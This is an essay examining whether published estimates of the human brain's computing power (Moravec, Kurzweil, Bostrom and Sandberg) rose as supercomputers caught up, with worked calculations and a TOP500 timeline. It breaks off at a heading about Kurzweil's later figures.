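# Have estimates of the brain's computing power risen as computers caught up?

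## What is being estimated, and what a drift would look like

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to match or imitate a human brain. Engineers, neuroscientists and forecasters have published such estimates since the 1950s. Some wanted to know how big a simulation of the brain would have to be, while others wanted to predict when hardware would match the brain. They could calculate the year from an estimate by assuming that computers gain speed at a steady rate. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind.

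More recent estimates tend to be higher. In 1988, Moravec's figure was about 10^13 operations per second, according to *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), when the fastest supercomputers managed between 10^9 and 10^10. Ten years later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) used about 10^14, and the fastest machine ran at a little over 10^12. By January 2022, popular science articles commonly put the brain at an exaflop, or 10^18, according to the blog essay *How Powerful Would a Genuinely Thinking Computer Have to Be?* (2022). A computer passed 10^18 on the standard benchmark a few months later. Between 1998 and 2022, the commonly quoted figure grew about ten-thousandfold and the speed of the fastest machine almost a millionfold. One possible explanation is that people raise the estimate whenever machines get close to it.

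Three points are too few to establish a trend, though, especially when there are so many to choose from. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasting, reports published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. Someone could just as easily pick a falling series from that range. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave 10^25 in 2008 for one kind of simulation, and in 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that less than 10^15 covers the brain's basic functional capacity. The kind of drift that ought to worry a forecaster is a rise over the years in the figure people give for the same quantity by the same method.

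### Neurons, synapses and operations per second

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends its own along a single long fibre, the axon. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. The axon's branches meet other neurons at synapses, where the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers often summarise the size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the two cells' recent activity.

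That textbook story is incomplete. Carlsmith's long report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), lists several more ways brain cells affect one another: chemicals that spread to whole groups of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, electric fields that reach neighbouring cells, and possibly signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Much of the disagreement over the figure is about how much of this a computer would have to reproduce.

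Estimates are usually given in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Moravec and other early authors used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The two units convert only roughly, because an instruction can be a comparison or a fetch from memory as well as an addition. People commonly treat one instruction as one operation, which turns 100 million MIPS into 10^14 FLOP/s. An error of two or three times in this conversion hardly matters when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

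Using these units doesn't require believing that neurons do arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes only that some number of operations per second would suffice for the brain's tasks, and that memory and data transfer keep up, which in practice they often do not. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

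The word "need" can also mislead. Most careful estimates give an amount of computing power that would be enough, and as Carlsmith notes, it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing less would do. An author can therefore raise an estimate to allow for mechanisms that may turn out to matter, without believing that the brain computes more than they previously thought.

### Three ways to reach a figure

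A synapse-counting estimate multiplies the number of synapses by their average rate of signals and by a cost per signal. Kurzweil's version from 1999 comes to

10^14 synapses × 200 operations per second each = 2 × 10^16.

The figure of 200 combines the signal rate with the number of operations per signal, and the total is proportional to it. If the average synapse instead passes one signal per second and each signal takes one operation, the same 10^14 synapses give 10^14 operations per second, a factor of 200 lower.

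A functional estimate starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The estimator works out what the program costs to run, then scales up by the size of the whole brain relative to the part. Moravec's sum of 1998 was of this type:

10^9 instructions per second for the part × 100,000 = 10^14.

The functional method is attractive because it depends only on the job the cells do, not on what goes on inside them, but that job is hard to identify. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight because it is uncertain how much computation it would take to replicate the chosen part fully, what some parts (the visual cortex, for example) do, and how closely a part such as the retina resembles the rest of the brain.

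An emulation estimate asks for the computing needed to simulate the brain's own parts at a stated level of detail, meaning the smallest parts that the simulation represents. It multiplies the number of parts by the updates per second and by the operations per update. With round numbers chosen purely for illustration:

10^14 synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 10 operations per update = 10^18.

A simulation of this design updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal is passing. This alone makes its estimate far higher than one that counts computation only when a signal passes. A more detailed simulation needs vastly more computing power still. For the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible, AI Impacts gives the figures, which all appeared in one document in one year, as 10^18 for a network of spiking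 neurons, 10^22 for the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cells' metabolism.

Other methods calculate an upper limit from the number of operations physics would permit on the brain's energy supply, or compare the brain's internal communication with a computer's. However, most figures in circulation come from one of the three calculations above, which give 10^14, 2 × 10^16 and 10^18 for the same 10^14 synapses. A reader comparing figures from different decades therefore has to check which calculation produced each one before concluding that estimates have risen.

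### When computers passed each mark

TOP500 (2026) is the newest (November) edition of a list that has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The speeds in the table come from these lists, except for the two Cray machines, which predate them. Their speeds are theoretical peaks.

| Date | Fastest machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Mark passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Cray-1 | 1.6 × 10^8 | |
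| 1985 | Cray-2 | 1.9 × 10^9 | |
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 6.0 × 10^10 | |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.1 × 10^12 | 10^12 |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | 3.6 × 10^13 | 10^13 |
| June 2005 | BlueGene/L | 1.4 × 10^14 | 10^14 |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.0 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| November 2011 | K computer | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 × 10^18 | 10^18 |
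| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | |

These speeds come from High Performance Linpack, a benchmark in which a machine solves an enormous system of linear equations using high-precision (64-bit) numbers. Other tests of the same machine give very different speeds. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reached 2.2 × 10^18 on Linpack and 7.9 × 10^18 on a test that allows lower precision, but only 2.2 × 10^16 on a test built around the data-heavy patterns of real applications. The highest of these speeds is about 360 times the lowest.

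Using lower-precision numbers can raise a computer's speed figure much further. Lux, an American machine new to the November list, reaches 317 petaflops (3.2 × 10^17) with 64-bit numbers and 40 exaflops (4 × 10^19) with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Whether Lux has matched a brain estimated at one exaflop depends on how much precision is needed to represent a synapse, and few people who quote brain figures mention precision.

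The ranking also no longer includes the largest computing facilities. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the two biggest AI data centres together hold the equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the two centres' combined peak is near 2 × 10^21 operations per second. That is about a thousand times LineShine's Linpack speed, although the two figures measure different kinds of work.

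The date when computers caught up also depends on the price of the machine. Moravec's 1998 forecast was that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. A national supercomputer is of little use to a researcher who cannot get time on it, and *How Powerful Would a Genuinely Thinking Computer Have to Be?* makes this point to explain why nobody had tested Kurzweil's figure ten years after the K computer reached it. By 2020, Carlsmith reports, about $10,000 bought a single chip, Nvidia's V100, with some 10^14 FLOP/s. Supercomputers reached Moravec's later figure in 2005, more than a decade before machines that an ordinary laboratory could afford.

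### Three explanations of a rise

If the estimates have risen, there are three possible explanations. People may have raised them because computers reached the old figure but still did not do what people do. Neuroscientists may have found more computation inside each cell than earlier authors had allowed for. Or later authors may have been estimating a different quantity, typically the computing power needed to simulate the brain's parts rather than the power needed to do the brain's work. Only the first two would count as drift, and drift that followed from discoveries would be justified.

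The charge that people raise their estimates as computers improve could refer to several motives. A sceptic may want the brain to stay out of computers' reach. Writers with that outlook are easy to find. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine*, for example, criticises a grossly oversimplified picture of the brain. But it also rejects the idea that the brain is usefully comparable to a digital computer, and anyone who rejects that idea has no use for an estimate in FLOP/s, high or low. Such sceptics may well encourage others to distrust a low estimate without ever publishing a higher one.

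By contrast, an optimist who promised that machines would equal people at 10^14, and then saw computers pass that figure without doing so, can rescue the forecast by raising the estimate to 10^16. The optimist can also blame the software. Carlsmith points out that both Moravec and Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone would not be sufficient, so a fast computer that does nothing clever does not by itself refute either man's figure. Some people who liked the old forecast are not disappointed. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025), an AI researcher's look back at Moravec's 1988 book, treats rough parity with the brain as having arrived in the 2020s, as predicted.

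A laboratory that wants a new computer has a reason to name a requirement somewhat beyond the machines it owns and about the size of the one it hopes to buy, even without an earlier failure. Such a figure would appear before the hardware, whereas the optimist's revision would come after it. The exaflop estimate was already common before any machine reached an exaflop on Linpack, so it cannot have come from disappointment with exaflop computers, though it could have come from disappointment with slower ones.

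If estimates rose because computers reached them, the revisions should follow the dates in the table. Authors who had accepted 10^13 or 10^14 should have started revising upward after 2002 or 2005, or in the later 2010s if affordable chips were what counted. Those who had accepted 10^16 should have followed after 2011. Estimates should also have kept rising past 10^18 after Frontier exceeded that figure in 2022. Authors should give weak reasons for their revisions, or say outright that the computers were disappointing. Estimates should rise even where the method stays the same, through more generous inputs that no new measurement justifies.

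If new neuroscience caused the estimates to rise, the pattern would be different. Increases should follow particular findings, papers should cite those findings, and the size of the increase should bear some relation to what the experimenters found. The three methods should also respond differently. A synapse-counting estimate should rise, because a discovery about synapses or dendrites would change the amount of computation it assigns to each signal. A functional estimate should stay about the same, because a program that already does the job of a patch of tissue will still do it however intricate the cells turn out to be. An increase in functional estimates alongside synapse-counting estimates would therefore be hard to explain by new neuroscience.

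If only the question has changed, estimates made by the same method should stay about the same. Synapse counts should stay close to one another, as should emulation estimates at the same level of detail, while the mix of estimates shifts as more people take up simulation. The high figures should be openly presented as estimates of what a simulation requires. High and low figures should also coexist at any given date, and Sandberg and Bostrom's three figures from 2008 show how far apart they can be.

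Timing is the weakest of these tests, because computers drive neuroscience as well as forecasts. Researchers attempt a detailed model of a neuron when they have a machine that can run it, and Carlsmith suggests that some models get little attention simply because they take too much computing to work with. Faster machines would therefore lead to more elaborate neuron models and more ambitious simulations even if nobody had changed the standard. All three explanations imply a rise that keeps pace with the TOP500, so the method behind each figure and the reasons its author gave have to count for more.

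Estimates of the number of cells in the brain have fallen. Neuroscientists long said that the brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, but a 2009 count, which Carlsmith cites, found about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. If neuroscience raised estimates of the brain's computing power, it did so by raising estimates of how much each cell computes.

The evidence on how much biological detail matters is thin, so estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith found that some of the experts he consulted start from simple models that have had some success and want proof that more detail matters, while others start from the full biophysics and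 want proof that any of it can be left out. Two people from these camps can read the same papers and reach estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. If the one who favors simple models published in 1998 and the other in 2018, estimates would appear to have risen even though neither person had changed their mind.

This is why authors who revised their own figures make the best test. Comparing one author's estimates removes most of the differences that distort comparisons between authors. Someone who publishes a new estimate after computers have improved brings the same temperament and usually the same idea of what is being matched, and often explains what changed. We can compare the date of the revision with the table and see which term in the calculation changed. However, there are few such authors, they can switch methods between books, and their published reasons may not be the real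 ones.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom each gave more than one estimate. Moravec had the most at stake because he held that computer power set the pace of AI progress, so it was harder for him than for most to blame the software if a fast enough machine failed to think.

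## Hans Moravec's figures from 1976 to 2004

Moravec started estimating the brain's computing power because his computer was too slow. In the early 1970s he was a student at Stanford, working on stereo vision with a PDP-10, the usual mainframe for AI research. It could not do even simple stereo vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec wanted to know how much more speed was needed. He first wrote up an answer in 1974. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) gave two calculations, one based on vision and one on the switching of neurons.

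### A million PDP-10s

The vision calculation is a functional estimate. Neurons near the retina do simple local jobs such as sharpening an image or picking out edges and motion. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each job as one operation on a million-pixel picture. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, and assumed that it computes as intensively as the retina does. The eye handles about ten images a second, which gives

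1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10,000 picture operations per second.

A PDP-10 running tight, hand-written code took at least 160 seconds over a single one. To keep up with the visual system would therefore take

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s.

Moravec then lowered his estimate because a computer is flexible and need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He called the reduction an order of magnitude, but his new figure for the visual system, "a mere 100,000" PDP-10s, was lower by a factor of 16.

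For the switching calculation he borrowed a measure from information theory. A device's power, on this measure, is the number of different states it could move to next, expressed in bits, divided by the time the move takes. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and each able to change once a millisecond:

40 × 10^9 bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

The PDP-10 executed one instruction per microsecond. Each instruction was a choice among 2^5 commands, 2^4 registers and 2^18 memory locations, or 27 bits, so the machine's power was at most 2.7 × 10^7 bits per second. Many different sequences of instructions end in the same state, which reduced the figure to 8.5 × 10^6. Moravec then added a little for data arriving from a disk and settled on 10^7. By this calculation the brain was four million times as powerful as the PDP-10, which he rounded to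 "about a million".

A PDP-10 managed about a million instructions per second, so in the units that later authors use the brain needs

10^6 PDP-10s × 10^6 instructions per second = 10^12 instructions per second,

or 4 × 10^12 without the rounding. Anyone who reads the 4 × 10^13 in the essay as operations rather than bits will overstate Moravec's first estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Moravec pointed out a weakness in the switching calculation himself. It counts every state that any wiring of the brain's neurons could reach, but only the states that the PDP-10's existing circuits and instruction set allow. Moravec estimated that if engineers could freely rewire the computer's components for each task, its power would be about 10^12 bits per second, and the brain's advantage would be about 40 instead of a million. He used the larger number because writing a program is so much easier than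 building a circuit. That is a sensible reason, but it means the million reflects the limits of programmed computers in the 1970s as much as the power of the brain. The vision calculation also depended on programming style. Had he written the picture operations in interpreted Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers, he would have needed 10 to 100 times as many machines.

Moravec thought a million PDP-10s would soon be affordable. A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors began selling to a mass market, and tenfold in the five after that. By 1986, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million machines. In fact, the fastest computer of the mid-1980s, the Cray-2, was about five hundred times too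 slow to reach 10^12 operations per second.

### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, answered the essay within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he questioned whether the computing power Moravec asked for was necessary or sufficient. He thought the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. He also thought nobody could guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. The two doubts are compatible because McCarthy saw ideas as what was missing in both cases. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

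McCarthy's best objection was to Moravec's vision calculation. If human vision amounts to a thousand operations on each picture, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, then the PDP-10 can do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, less than nine hours. Moravec should therefore have been able to demonstrate a computer that could see, though slowly. McCarthy also rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that AI already had brute-force solutions to most of its problems.

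Moravec argued in the essay that more computing power would let researchers try competing schemes and learn from the results, and a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't try many. This is a good reason to want faster computers, and it partly answers McCarthy. But it doesn't show that a machine of a particular speed will be able to see, and it doesn't answer McCarthy's point that Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a program nobody had written.

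Neither man seems to have changed his view much. McCarthy reviewed the manuscript of Moravec's book *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. His *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) describes the projections of computer power as "rather dull, though not inaccurate", so he did not dispute the hardware trend. In replies published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec was still saying that McCarthy and others had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and takes trillions of operations per second.

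### From 10^12 to 10^13

The estimate stayed at a million PDP-10s through the 1970s. Moravec repeated both calculations in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which he updated in 1978, and again in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). In the second paper he reasoned that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so if vision needs 100,000 PDP-10s, the whole brain would need a million.

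Ten years later *Mind Children* gave a higher estimate, which has been cited as two different numbers. John Nagle's newsgroup post *Building a brain, revisited* (January 1990) cited the book for 10^14 bits per second. Moravec's own *The Universal Robot* (1991) cited it for ten trillion (10^13) arithmetic operations per second. In the book, he wrote that a humanlike computer would require ten teraops, which is also 10^13 operations per second. The two numbers are probably the same estimate in different units. Moravec had valued the PDP-10's million instructions per second at 10^7 bits per second, or ten bits per instruction, and at that rate 10^14 bits is 10^13 instructions. On that reading, the 1988 figure is 10^13 operations per second, and his estimate did rise in 1998.

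Nagle's use of the number shows how easily an estimate can change when one author takes it from another. He assumed that each floating-point operation yields 64 bits, so he divided the number by 64 and concluded that 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second would be enough. Some 8,000 of Motorola's latest chips could supply that, in a machine he priced at $32 million. At Moravec's conversion rate, he would have needed about 50,000 chips.

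In 2004 Moravec explained the rise from 10^12 to 10^13 by saying that he had redone the calculation more carefully in the mid-1980s. From the known function of the retina, he worked out that its edge and motion detection would take a billion operations per second, then scaled up to the whole brain by the number of neurons. But he had already based his 1976 vision calculation on the retina, and his figure for the computing power needed to imitate it was much the same. A PDP-10 executes 1.6 × 10^8 instructions in 160 seconds, or 160 for each of a million pixels. Processing ten pictures a second therefore takes 1.6 × 10^9 instructions per second, close to the billion of the 1980s.

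What had gone was the allowance. If we scale the 1976 figure up by a thousand for the visual cortex, and by ten more for the rest of the brain, we get

1.6 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 10 = 1.6 × 10^13,

which is roughly the estimate of 1988. The allowance of 16 was all that had kept the vision calculation down to 10^12. In the 1978 essay it may already have turned into a slip. There Moravec equated 10,000 retinal operations per second with 3 million an hour, when the right number is 36 million, and without that step the vision and switching calculations would have disagreed by a factor of about ten. Moravec's retrospective doesn't mention the allowance, so this explanation is an inference from his numbers. If it is right, the first increase came from dropping a discount for clever programming that he had chosen by judgement in the first place, and that McCarthy had thought too small.

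Computers can't have caused this increase by catching up, because even the fastest supercomputers of 1988 were at least a hundred times slower than Moravec's old estimate. According to *Power and Presence* (1998), his summary of a chapter from his second book, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper over those decades, but research budgets shrank just as fast, and laboratories went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Moravec didn't cite any discovery about neurons as a reason for the increase. He was still estimating what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so the question had not changed either.

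It is also hard to argue that Moravec's early estimate served his interests by being low. He recalled that colleagues in the 1970s thought 10^12 horribly pessimistic. In the essay he updated in 1978, he complained that AI researchers avoided the subject of inadequate hardware, partly for fear that funders would decide AI was impractical. He said he wanted bigger computers, but a researcher seeking a grant would be unlikely to start by asking for a machine a million times faster.

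### The sum of 1998

The 1998 estimate is the one people usually quote. Moravec worked it out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), another extract from the second book, and used the same sum in the paper of that year. The human retina has about 100 million neurons, but only a million of them send fibres down the optic nerve. Each of those fibres reports a difference in brightness across a small patch of the image or from one moment to the next. Moravec counted this as one edge or motion detection and put the rate at about ten per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for a comparable detection, so the retina is worth

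100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second,

or 100 million MIPS.

The estimate for the retina is the same billion as in 1988. Only the scaling factor changed, rising from 10,000 to 100,000. Moravec explained that he had switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This assumes that a larger cell does more computing, which may be roughly true. But the brain's volume also includes long-distance wiring and cells that are not neurons, and it isn't obvious that these perform as many instructions per cubic millimetre as the retina's tightly packed circuits.

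It is unclear how Moravec arrived at the earlier factor. In 1998 he gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the whole brain at 10^12. He may have used different counts in the 1980s, or picked a value between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes. Neuron counts were uncertain at the time. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle allowed anything from 10^10 to 10^12 neurons in the brain, which made it 100 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He also assumed that each detection happens about 100 times a second, not ten, and arrived at 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Scaling a single value for the retina by Moravec's 1998 figures gives 10^12 by neurons and 10^14 by volume. Every estimate Moravec published between 1976 and 2004 falls within that range.

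The volume ratio is approximate, because Moravec described the retina only as under a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain more than 30,000 times as large. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he scaled by weight instead, at 50,000 MIPS per gram. That gives 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain, which he rounded to almost 100 million. He called this a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. It assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the visual system. He stated that assumption explicitly in *ripples and puddles*, an essay of 2000 that kept the figure of 100 trillion.

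He also offered two checks on the result. One was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec rated its specialised chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a human brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. Moravec's 1988 estimate would have made it about a third, which might also have seemed plausible. The match is harder to reconcile with his 1976 estimate, which implies that Deep Blue had three times the power of Kasparov's whole brain and still beat him only narrowly.

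The other check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, which again suggests 100 million MIPS for the brain. Moravec noted that the ratio holds for computers because people configure them to work at human speeds. The ratio also varies widely, because video processors have many MIPS per megabyte and data archives have few, so an estimate of 10 million MIPS would have passed this check almost as well.

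Robots provided better evidence, but only for the low end of the scale. A program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Programs running at 10 MIPS took about an hour to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, which suggested that 10,000 MIPS should be enough for that task. Moravec admitted that he had no data beyond that point, and the estimate for the human brain is ten thousand times higher.

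Moravec's 1998 figure of 100 million MIPS is an estimate of the computing power needed to run efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, not to emulate each neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses per second.

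The increase from 10^13 to 10^14 counts as drift under the definition used here, because Moravec estimated the same quantity by the same method and got a figure ten times higher. None of the three explanations fits it well. His stated reason concerns the size of neurons, but anatomists had long known that neurons vary in size, and he cited no new measurement. He changed his mind about how to extrapolate from the one piece of brain he thought he understood.

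### Did the computers push him?

The table sets each estimate beside Moravec's forecast for affordable hardware and the date when the fastest supercomputer reached the estimated speed.

| Year | Brain estimate (instructions per second) | Moravec's hardware forecast | Fastest supercomputer reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million machine in about ten years | June 1997 |
| 1978 | 10^12 | $10 million machine by the 21st century | June 1997 |
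| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | June 2002 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | June 2005 |

Moravec raised his estimate each time before a computer had reached the old one. He abandoned 10^12 nine years before ASCI Red reached it, and 10^13 four years before the Earth Simulator did. This timing doesn't fit the idea that he raised his estimates because fast machines had failed to think.

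Moravec's 1978 hardware forecast held up well. He had calculated that 10,000 of the best scientific computers, at a total cost of $100 billion, would match a brain, and that prices would fall ten-thousandfold in twenty years. In 1998 he reported that the largest supercomputers did a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. By his original estimate, human-equivalent hardware already existed. By his 1988 estimate, the same machines were a few times too slow, and by his new one they were within a factor of a hundred of matching a brain. This is some evidence for the suspicion that he kept the target out of reach.

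Still, the suspicion doesn't fit the rest of what Moravec wrote at the time. He had another explanation for why supercomputers were not thinking, which would have worked just as well with the lower estimate. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, and he expected machines with human abilities to make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He was not writing out of disappointment either. AI's computers had at last begun to speed up, from 1 MIPS in 1990 to more than 100 in 1997, and robots were driving long distances by themselves. In 2004 he remembered the new calculation as part of updating the book to reflect this progress.

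The higher estimate did not postpone his forecast. In 1988 he expected the $1,000 machine by 2030, and in 1998 he expected it in the 2020s. Computers had been doubling in speed every 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. The tenfold increase in the requirement added three to five years, but the faster improvement in hardware offset the delay, which Moravec called fortunate. With the old estimate, the new hardware trend would have brought the date forward by several years, so raising the estimate helped to keep it where it was. His published reasons do not settle whether he noticed this while he was choosing between neurons and volume.

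Moravec gave those reasons partly from memory, and his 2004 account contains errors. It describes the 1988 forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, whereas the price in the book was $1,000. It also gives the misleading impression that he turned to the retina only in the 1980s. But the essays of 1991 and 1998 support his explanation of the most important step, from 10^13 to 10^14, because both use the same figure of a billion for the retina but multiply it by different factors.

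By the time Moravec wrote the retrospective, several supercomputers had passed his 1988 estimate. Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, well within the price and deadline he had forecast in *Mind Children*. He left his estimate at 10^14 and remarked that such machines weren't available for robotics work. His own company's self-navigating vehicles ran on about a billion operations per second, which by his figures matched the computing power of a guppy's brain.

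## Higher figures for closer copies of the brain in Kurzweil, Bostrom and Sandberg

Moravec gave one figure at a time, so each new estimate replaced the last. Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published several at once, with a lower figure for a machine as capable as a person and a higher one for a simulation that copies the brain's cells. The highest figures in the roadmap Bostrom wrote with the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg in 2008 are far higher than his low figure from 1998. To tell whether Kurzweil and Bostrom raised their estimates for matching a person, we have to compare only their lower figures over time.

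### Kurzweil's figures of 1999 and 2005

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10^16 by counting synapses. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he gave three functional estimates instead. For one of them, he scaled up Moravec's estimate from the retina by weight and got about 10^14.

Another came from hearing. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had written programs that reproduce parts of the human auditory system, including the part that locates a sound from the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by a thousand:

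10^11 × 1,000 = 10^14.

The words "at least" matter here. If those regions hold 1 percent of the neurons, the whole brain comes to only 10^13.

The highest of the three came from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced the function of 10,000 of its neurons with 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that gives

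10^4 × 10^11 = 10^15.

This has the same weakness as Moravec's scaling of the retina, because the cerebellum's neurons are small and tightly packed. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of Kurzweil's latest book, the cerebellum has three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. The cerebellum would then need 7.5 × 10^14 calculations per second, and scaling that figure up by volume instead of by number of neurons would give 7.5 × 10^15 for the whole brain.

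Kurzweil concluded that 10^14 to 10^15 would probably be enough, but he used 10^16 for the rest of the book. He called this more conservative, given how little of the brain anyone had reverse engineered. The extra factor of 10 to 100 was a judgement, and it brought him back to roughly the figure he had published in 1999, six years earlier. It also put his target beyond Blue Gene/L, IBM's new supercomputer, which he expected to reach 3.6 × 10^14. His 1999 figure was already beyond that machine's reach, so he had not raised his estimate to escape it, though a suspicious reader could see the margin as a way to avoid explaining why Blue Gene/L didn't think.

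The figure that did look new was 10^19. Kurzweil gave it for uploading, which means capturing a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality in a computer. He thought this might require simulating individual neurons and even portions of them. He again started with 10^14 connections, and assumed that each one resets in five milliseconds and so can pass 200 signals per second. To allow for the complex interactions in dendrites and elsewhere in the cell, he charged 1,000 calculations for each signal:

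10^14 × 200 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^19,

which he rounded to 10^19. The first two terms are the whole of the 1999 sum. In 1999 Kurzweil had in effect allowed one calculation per signal, and in 2005 he allowed a thousand. If he had still been using that sum for a machine of equal ability, his estimate would have risen a thousandfold, with new models of neurons as the reason. Instead he assigned the larger result to uploading and supported the smaller one with functional estimates.

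Kurzweil included dendrites in his estimate for a copy of the brain but left them out of his estimate for a machine that only had to be as clever as one. He argued that a program can reproduce what a region does without simulating each cell in it. He compared this to implantable devices that regulate insulin in place of the pancreas. They use a method similar to the organ's but do not model each of the islet cells that make insulin, and there would be no point in doing so.

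The analogy supports Kurzweil's reasoning better than it supports his lower figure. Doctors know what the pancreas has to achieve when it regulates insulin, and they can check a device by measuring blood sugar. It is much less clear what most of the brain has to achieve, so if a program leaves out the dendrites and performs worse than the tissue it replaces, its designer may not find out until the whole machine performs poorly. The lower figure therefore depends on someone working out what each region does, which Kurzweil expected to take about a decade longer than getting the hardware.

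He made the same split for memory. For functional memory, he started from the roughly 100,000 chunks of knowledge that an expert masters in one field. He took these to be 1 percent of what a person knows, which gives 10^7 chunks, and allowed a million bits for each, for a total of 10^13 bits. To record the state of every connection, he allowed 10^4 bits for each of 10^14 connections, for a total of 10^18 bits, 100,000 times as much. Blue Gene/L was to have about 10^15 bits of main storage, which was 100 times what functional memory needed but only a thousandth of what recording every connection would take.

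Readers could still easily confuse the two targets, partly because Kurzweil called 10^16 conservative in one passage and 10^19 the most conservative estimate in another.

### The lower figure in 2012 and 2024

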